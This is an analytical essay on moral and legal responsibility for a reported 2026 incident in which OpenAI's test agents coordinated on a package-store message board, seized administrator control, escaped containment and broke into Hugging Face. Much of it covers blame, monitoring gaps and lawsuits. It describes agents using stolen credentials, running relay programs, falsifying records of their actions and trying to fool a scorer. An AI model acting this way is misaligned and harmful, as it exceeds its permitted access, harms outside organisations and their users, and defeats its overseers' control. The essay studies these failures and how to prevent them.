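A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody can predict exactly how it will happen. A person who leaves a campfire burning in a dry forest can foresee a fire without knowing which tree will catch first. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents in the same benchmark had used the package store as a message board and a route to other systems. They also knew that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI says the agents did this through a previously unknown flaw. It was reasonable to expect agents in new tests to look for another flaw in the same software.

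An attack on another company was harder to predict, but it had partial precedents. On 13 May, an agent used a stranger's Hugging Face login. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed logins and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a program there that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence of a link between this activity and the July attack, and it does not report that anyone noticed the activity at the time.

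OpenAI had tools that might have detected the agents' actions. It already monitored models' chains of thought, but mainly when staff used the models for coding, and less in research runs. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI built up that system after learning what to look for, so the claim may overstate what monitoring would have achieved in July. But it suggests that better monitoring was technically possible.

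The warning of 27 June is the strongest ground for blame because it does not depend on hindsight. Responders already knew about the board when the on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. The compromise they found on 5 July was more serious, yet the tests resumed two days later.

In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it says that they should have. The second wording goes further because it admits a failure to meet a standard, not just a missed opportunity. Critics find "could" too weak. They argue that contact between supposedly isolated agents was alarming regardless of the damage done so far, and that staff should have stopped the tests and told senior managers.

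One could argue in the staff's defence that security teams receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and that a harmless-looking exchange of notes did not clearly fit the usual categories of security incident. OpenAI makes a similar point about the categories. The decision of 27 June is hard to judge without knowing how many comparable alerts responders handled. The defence is less persuasive for the restart, because by then agents had taken control of a company server.

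### Commercial and competitive pressure

Developers respond to incentives too. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to less careful rivals, so each company can have a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The numbers in the table below are invented, and higher ones are better for the company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
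| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company hurries | 4 | 1 |

The company gains by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If the rival faces the same choice, both hurry and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that nearly 1,400 technology company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, called on the US government in July to plan for a coordinated slowdown. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote after the attack that no laboratory had a robust solution to these problems and that such efforts could give everyone more time.

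Competition helps to explain why a company trains persistent agents and tests them very quickly, but it is a weaker excuse for the restart. The alternative was to leave one group of tests switched off for longer, a far smaller sacrifice than halting development. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and later removed the package store from the research environment, so these precautions were possible. The sacrifice may have seemed larger before anyone knew about the attack.

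Commercial pressure is a plausible influence on the decision to restart, but no published account links the decision to a deadline or a rival's product. OpenAI says only that its controls balanced security with usefulness, based on the threats it understood at the time.

Platformer argues that technology companies are more likely to improve their products when they risk being sued. It cites tests by the evaluation laboratory Transluce, in which GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82 per cent of simulated conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6 per cent. OpenAI faced public concern and lawsuits between the two models, but the comparison does not isolate their effect because the company also changed its models in many other ways.

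### Many hands and the people on call

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision that causes harm, it may be hard to find anyone who had both the knowledge and the power to prevent it.

OpenAI's account fits this description, with several groups each accounting for part of what happened. The responders on 27 June knew about the board, but the leaders responsible for the response to the July outage did not appreciate its existence or significance. The people who trained the models had rewarded some of the behaviour without noticing it. The developers of ExploitGym had unintentionally included impossible tasks.

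Thompson later argued for holding people responsible for the design of organisations. This seems right for the gap between OpenAI's responders and its leaders. A leader who did not know about the board has an excuse for not acting on it, but whoever designed the reporting system has to explain why the information did not reach the leader. OpenAI now plans to specify which findings staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may pause a run. The plan suggests these rules were not clear enough in July.

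Focusing on the responders risks blaming them unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When such a system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even if they had little control, which protects the system and its makers.

The on-call staff of 27 June could become a crumple zone. They gave advice that turned out badly, but OpenAI has not said what guidance they had, whether they could stop the tests themselves or why they thought stopping them was unnecessary. Outsiders can, however, read hundreds of words of the agents' reasoning about joining the attack.

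OpenAI's new procedure gives responders more power, since OpenAI expects them to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reduces the mismatch between blame and control that Elish describes. But if serious alerts are frequent and the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the procedure could leave a tired employee with half an hour to make a decision for which the whole company should answer.

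### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the standard argument for a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote and that its makers cannot foresee. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible in such cases, because blaming the makers would be unfair and the machine is not a suitable target for blame.

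Parts of the July attack support his view. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or taught the agents a language of holds and vetoes. It would be unreasonable to blame a researcher for failing to predict 38148c's specific discoveries.

One reply is that Matthias sets the standard of prediction too high. A developer can know that a system is likely to look for ways round its restrictions without knowing which way it will find, and the developer controls whether to run it. On this view, the developer is to blame for the earlier decision to run the system, so there is no responsibility gap. The reply works well for the restart, which followed several warnings, but would work less well for a first incident.

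In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that advanced technology creates a special problem for responsibility. He argued that holding someone responsible includes asking for reasons and demanding changes as well as blaming, and that people can adapt these practices to new cases. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm.

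The case for culpability is fairly strong, at least for OpenAI as an organisation, but public accountability is weaker. METR agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies from the inquiry, so no published independent investigation has established who decided what.

The agents themselves are the remaining candidates for blame. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons, so they could respond to moral considerations to some extent. Many philosophers treat this ability as part of being responsible. Someone might conclude that an agent that understood a rule and broke it deserves blame as a person would.

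It is unclear what blaming the agents could achieve or mean. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a machine cannot be responsible if it cannot suffer punishment. Even on a less demanding view, to blame someone is to ask them to acknowledge a wrong, change and make amends, but most of the agents' runs ended within days. Locking the research model away, as OpenAI did, was more like withdrawing a dangerous product than punishing a wrongdoer. An agent that remembered its conduct and changed in response to criticism would be a better candidate for blame.

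### The message board as a group agent

Perhaps responsibility lies with the collective. Many descriptions of the attack treat the agents as a single actor. In *AI for the Common Good?*, the historian Olcott (2026) writes that the agents decided "their best bet was collective action" and sees a lesson about solidarity. OpenAI's report says that "the collective" gained access and completed its objectives, although METR found that the agents never achieved their main aim of fooling the scorer in general.

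Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for such talk in *Group Agency* (2011). A group is an agent if it has states that work as beliefs, states that work as goals, and the ability to act on them, with reasonable consistency between them. Members who are each consistent do not guarantee a consistent group. Suppose three agents think an attack is worthwhile only if the scorer checks transcripts and Hugging Face holds information about the scorer:

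| | Does the scorer check transcripts? | Does Hugging Face hold the information? | Is the attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's views are consistent, but there is a majority for each of the two reasons for the attack and a majority against the attack itself. A group that wants to act as one needs a procedure to resolve such conflicts. For example, it could vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows from them.

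The message board met some of the conditions. Its users shared the belief that the scorer was strict, which outlasted individual agents because they passed it on. Some shared beliefs also changed with the evidence. Agents at first suspected that memory errors were restarting their virtual machines, but dropped the idea when others reported restarts without heavy memory use. They then built an automatic logging system to test other explanations. Agents organised much of this work around shared aims and acted on the results.

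The board also had a kind of authority. One agent that obtained a set of cloud credentials noted in its reasoning that there was no hold on them and that the board did not prohibit using them outside Hugging Face, and it took the lack of a prohibition as permission. After 13 July, a new set of agents found the board and adopted its system of signed messages, so some practices continued after the members changed.

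But the board had no procedure for settling what the group believed or would do. Any agent could announce a plan, holds failed when others ignored them, and coordinators could not compel anyone. The clearest example is the move to Hugging Face, when an agent called MARB051 posted an alert and created a place to organise the work, and hundreds of agents switched over. METR describes no collective decision to attack, and the agents seem to have followed one another rather than decided as a group.

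Smaller teams came closer. The team that guarded a replacement file had an owner, a rule about who could write to it and a way to handle the owner's absence. On the wider board, a veto could settle a narrow question. One veto stopped a proposed email to a researcher, but only because the agent that had asked for consent chose to obey it.

List and Pettit also require that a group agent face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes before it can be held responsible. The board's users faced such a choice and could recognise what was wrong with attacking another company. The board least clearly meets the control condition, because it had no way to bind 700 agents to a decision to stop. Some teams may have been group agents, but the case for holding the whole board responsible as one is weak.

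OpenAI meets the conditions much more clearly. It has managers who can commit it to a decision, procedures for changing its policies, and records that remain when staff leave. On List and Pettit's view, a company can be responsible even where no employee's share of the blame is large, which partly answers the problem of many hands. Employees may still be responsible for their own faults when the company is held responsible.

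### Whether goals excuse the developer

If the agents really were pursuing goals, a defender of OpenAI could say that they chose the attack and that their choice breaks the causal link between the company and the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a similar principle for people in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If someone leaves a ladder in a garden and a burglar uses it, the burglary is normally the burglar's act.

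The principle is hard to apply to AI agents because it covers free and informed choices by people who can answer for them, and it is doubtful that the agents qualify. The principle is also weaker when someone has a duty to prevent exactly that kind of choice. A guard who falls asleep is not excused because the thief chose to steal. Similarly, OpenAI's test environment was meant to contain agents that were trying to break into software.

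Some harms are also easier to foresee when an agent is goal-directed, because it will probably look for a way round a barrier. A developer that deliberately trained the agent to be persistent has more reason to expect this, and so more reason to build strong barriers and to stop a run when the agent starts testing them.

An agent's goals could still reduce its developer's blame if the agent had behaved well in thorough tests and then developed a harmful aim that the developer had no reason to suspect. The aim would help the developer's defence because it was unforeseeable, not because it belonged to the agent.

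### Whether incentives make every outcome the developer's fault

If the agents were responding to rewards and tasks, everything they did may seem to be OpenAI's fault. The company chose the training, budgets and tests, and the agents only did what those choices made likely.

A developer's blame depends partly on what it knew and did about the danger, not only on the incentives it gave its agents. Two developers might train identical agents with identical rewards. One repairs its faulty tasks, seals the test network and monitors the agents' reasoning, but an agent escapes without warning through an unknown flaw. The other learns that agents have already escaped, makes a partial repair and restarts the tests. Incentives explain the agents' behaviour equally well in both cases, but the second developer deserves much more blame.

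OpenAI did not choose all of the incentives in July. The agents were trying to satisfy a check that they had read about in the benchmark's documentation but that OpenAI had not implemented. OpenAI is responsible for using the benchmark and for the warning in its instructions, but this does not mean that it intended, or should have predicted, the particular mistake that 1,200 agents shared.

If acting on incentives removes responsibility from AI agents, it also seems to remove it from the people this argument is used to blame. OpenAI's managers responded to competition, its researchers to their managers and its rivals to one another. A better view is that incentives explain conduct without excusing it when the person could recognise a reason to act differently and had a reasonable alternative. OpenAI's managers could recognise such a reason and, as far as the published evidence shows, had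 a reasonable alternative.

### Who should answer and repair the harm

The harm can be repaired before people agree on who is to blame. OpenAI decided to run the tests and benefited from what it learned about its models, while Hugging Face had no say in the tests. It is fair for a party that creates a risk for its own purposes to bear the cost when the risk harms an outsider, even if it took every reasonable precaution. OpenAI can also pay, change its systems and explain what happened, none of which the agents can do.

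Testing dangerous models before release benefits the public, and heavy costs could discourage developers from doing it. This is a reason to share the cost among developers, perhaps through insurance or a common fund, rather than leave it with the company that happened to be attacked.

OpenAI has done part of this work by telling Hugging Face about the connection and helping JFrog, the maker of the package store, reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. The people whose private data the agents copied have a claim to know what was taken and whether the public copies are gone. Whether they or Hugging Face can also demand compensation is a question of legal liability.

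To answer fully for the attack, OpenAI would also have to explain who approved the restart, what they had been told and why nobody passed on what the responders had found on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

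## Legal responsibility and official inquiries

When software does harm that nobody ordered, courts apply rules that legislators and judges made for people, employers and products. The rules require different proof. A prosecutor in a computer-crime case usually has to show what a person intended or knew, whereas a claimant in a negligence case has to show only that the defendant was careless. By late November 2026, no court had decided how any of these rules applies to the attack on Hugging Face.

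### Computer crime

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. California's equivalent, section 502 of its Penal Code, covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes data without permission. Under both laws, the term "person" can include a company but not a program.

In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread faster than he expected and disabled computers across the internet. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage. On intent, prosecutors had to prove only that he meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use.

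OpenAI wanted its agents to break into the software in their exercises, but there is no published evidence that any employee wanted them to enter Hugging Face. Forlini reported that the company did not know they had entered it until about a week later.

A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court limited this to defendants who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. On the published account, OpenAI's restart of the tests on 7 July looks more like a failure to understand a warning. A prosecutor could also try to attribute the combined knowledge of different employees to the company. One appeals court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but another rejected it in a civil fraud case in 2010. Even taken together, OpenAI's staff may not have known about the break-in at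 Hugging Face while it was happening.

The agents often knew that they had no permission. If a court attributed that knowledge to OpenAI, intent would be much easier to prove, but no court has decided whether the law allows this.

The nearest precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether its owner knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. This made sense because the program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected his choices. The case of the OpenAI agents differs because nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling them to attack Hugging Face.

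*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that courts should hold the people and companies behind AI to objective standards of care, because the AI has no intentions to examine. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Under this approach, an agent's goals and knowledge could help show that it had broken the law.

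Hugging Face could bring civil claims under both statutes. However, the federal act rules out claims for the negligent design of software, so proving that OpenAI had been careless would not be enough.

### Negligence

A claim for negligence does not require proof of intent. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. A company cannot defend itself by saying it was unaware of a risk if a reasonable company would have known about it.

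Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping the cybersecurity tests closed for another week would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and that an attack on an outside company would cause a loss of $20 million. The result depends on the probability that a reasonable company would have assigned to an attack:

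at 2 per cent: 0.02 × $20 million = $0.4 million, so the restart was reasonable

at 20 per cent: 0.20 × $20 million = $4 million, so the restart was careless

These figures are invented, and California judges do not ask juries to do this calculation. But it shows why the two sides would argue about what OpenAI should have understood from the warning of 27 June.

OpenAI could be liable even if the agents acted on their own goals. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. The teenagers had a goal and chose how to pursue it, but the station had created the incentive. A court could therefore accept that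 both goals and incentives explain the July attack and still find OpenAI negligent.

The type of loss may be a greater obstacle. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court refused to compensate businesses that lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI could argue that the cost of investigating an intrusion and replacing credentials is also purely financial. Hugging Face could reply that its loss was not purely financial, because the agents ran code on its servers. No court has decided whether an AI developer owes outsiders a duty to contain its tests, or which of these losses it would have to pay for.

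Some scholars want to remove the need to prove carelessness. US courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI in the same way. A claimant against OpenAI would then have to prove only that the tests caused a harm of the kind that makes such testing dangerous.

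### Product liability

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of US law that many courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A court would treat a tendency to break out of tests as a feature of the design, without needing to decide whether the product had goals. The claimant would have to show that a safer design was available. OpenAI has supplied some evidence that one was, by reporting that production instructions and software reduced attacks by a factor of more than 100.

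These rules apply to companies that sell or distribute products, but OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the internal research model. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes the experimental model as "released", but OpenAI was running it in an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, but in July OpenAI was using it for its own purposes.

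Product claims against OpenAI have concerned ChatGPT. Florida has accused the company of negligence and sued it under strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Watwe, 2026) describes a private claim for design defect and failure to warn. Courts have said little about such claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge allowed claims about the design of a chatbot app to go ahead, but the parties settled before trial.

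The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its recitals state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help a company such as Hugging Face.

### The law of agency

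In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is often legally responsible for what the agent does. AI companies use the word differently. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) classes computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so a claimant would have to prove that OpenAI did something wrong in using the tool.

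A Canadian tribunal considered a related argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned advice to a customer rather than an attack on another company.

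A court could still apply the rules on employers' liability to AI agents. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it has forbidden them, but usually not when an employee acts for purposes unrelated to the job. An agent that attacked Hugging Face to pass its exercise was doing the work OpenAI had given it, though in a forbidden way, so its goal would strengthen the case against the company. OpenAI's liability would be less clear for an agent that joined only to help others with different exercises, although those exercises were also OpenAI's. No court has decided whether these rules apply to AI agents.

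### Agents from several companies

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from different companies act together. For example, an agent from company A might post a stolen login on a public wiki, and an agent from company B might use it to break into a hospital's computers. A conspiracy claim requires an agreement, but the two companies may not have known their agents were in contact. There is a similar gap in antitrust law when pricing programs coordinate without an agreement between their owners.

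Negligence fits better if both companies were careless. Under California law, each would generally be liable for the hospital's whole financial loss if their carelessness combined to cause it. If the loss was $10 million and a jury found A 30 per cent at fault, the hospital could still collect the full amount from A, which could then try to recover $7 million from B. But if A had taken reasonable care, the hospital could not recover from A by proving that B had been careless.

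*Summers v. Tice* (1948) might help a victim who could not tell which company's agent had caused the damage. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. This approach depends on both defendants having been careless.

Evidence would be harder to obtain if the agents belonged to two companies. METR could match messages with the reasoning of both sender and reader because OpenAI held all the records. Each company would hold only its own agents' reasoning, and a claimant would need a court order to get both sets.

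According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026), nonprofits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a SpaceX company asked a California court on 12 November to freeze the companies' development of advanced AI. The suit concerns the danger of what the companies are building, so it may not settle how to divide liability for a joint attack.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

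Hugging Face has indicated it will not take legal action. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead. It filed the case in San Francisco on 29 September. Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* notes that LASST wants an injunction and its legal costs, not damages.

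LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502, but that section gives the right to sue to the owner of the computers. The group therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful or unfair business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST claims that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided that an organisation spent the resources on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit.

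Even if LASST can sue, it must prove knowing access to win on section 502. The group argues in a blog post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, that developers can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". A court could agree and still find that nobody at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge. LASST also alleges that OpenAI disabled safeguards and then failed to supervise the tests carefully. That conduct would be stronger evidence of an unfair practice than of a computer crime. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

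California's own case avoids some of these difficulties. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on 16 November, the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It denies that the systems went "rogue" and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

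To prove a public nuisance, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. OpenAI's knowledge will matter here too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. The state could more easily prove that OpenAI knew its models could attack software than that it knew of a particular break-in. But most of the known harm fell on specific organisations, so the state must also show a danger to the wider public.

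OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may help show that containment is difficult, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owners of two tugboats liable in negligence for not carrying working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs had them. Learned Hand, who wrote the decision, thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

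California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the figure of 80 is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also lists access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

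California is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It has named two OpenAI organisations, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation:

80 incidents × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

700 agents × $2,500 × 2 = $3.5 million

The penalties could be much larger if misleading statements to customers were counted. Even then, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, might cost the company more.

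### Investigations by regulators and politicians

In August, state attorneys general raised the possibility of legal action in a joint letter, telling OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Investigators have since used their powers to demand records that a private claimant would find hard to get.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. On 14 October it sent formal demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and that the commission plans to seek testimony from top executives.

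The FTC does not have to prove intent. It can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court allowed the FTC to treat a hotel group's poor data security as unfair after hackers stole guests' details. Those guests were Wyndham's own customers, but OpenAI's agents copied the data of another company's users. A claim that OpenAI deceived its own customers about safety would avoid this problem.

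Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that such investigations can end in civil penalties. But for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the FTC can usually seek penalties only if it obtains an order and the company then breaks it.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and demanded the company's records on rogue AI activity by 1 October. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue the tests and said OpenAI had known that its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's investigation did not establish when the company became aware of the misbehaviour.

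A Senate inquiry cannot decide liability, but internal records of the June and July warnings could help a claimant prove negligence. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by referring to the investigation it had already carried out and published.

Arizona has gone further and opened a criminal investigation, which its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced on 18 November. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that it concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks" by AI agents. According to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), Mayes's office was collecting access records from banks and had not decided whether to bring charges. It has not named the banks or said whether the agents worked together.

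| Proceeding | Started | Reported position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LASST's lawsuit | 29 September | No ruling; OpenAI denies the claim |
| Lawsuit against five developers | 12 November | Newly filed |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | No ruling; OpenAI says the state has singled it out |
| FTC inquiry | Summer | Gathering evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Hawley's inquiry | 9 September | Answers were due on 1 October |
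| Arizona's criminal investigation | Announced 18 November | No decision on charges |

None of the reports describes a settlement over the Hugging Face attack.

### Duties to report and to accept audits

Lawsuits assign responsibility after harm has happened, but some statutes give developers duties in advance. A company can breach these duties whether or not it was to blame for an incident.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, a few weeks after the attack.

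The act probably does not cover the internal research model, because it excludes research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. It is more likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU in July. But the incident would also have to meet the act's definition of serious, which requires a result such as death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice that calls for a report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. No court has decided how these rules apply when a test of a commercial model harms an outsider.

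The act's other reporting duty, in Article 73, applies to high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as some used in hiring. It would not cover a research model under test.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to covering internal tests. Since January 2026, developers of the largest models have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if the developer has not released the model. But the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it, and it must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

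The July attack might not meet that definition. The agents took control of OpenAI's package store, and some of them falsified records of their actions. But they were mostly trying to deceive a scorer, and nobody has shown that the incident raised the risk of a disaster on that scale.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits, which can find weak controls before anyone is harmed. To help in a case like this one, an auditor would have to examine the company's research systems as well as its released products. The auditor would also need access that the company could not limit, which METR did not have at OpenAI.
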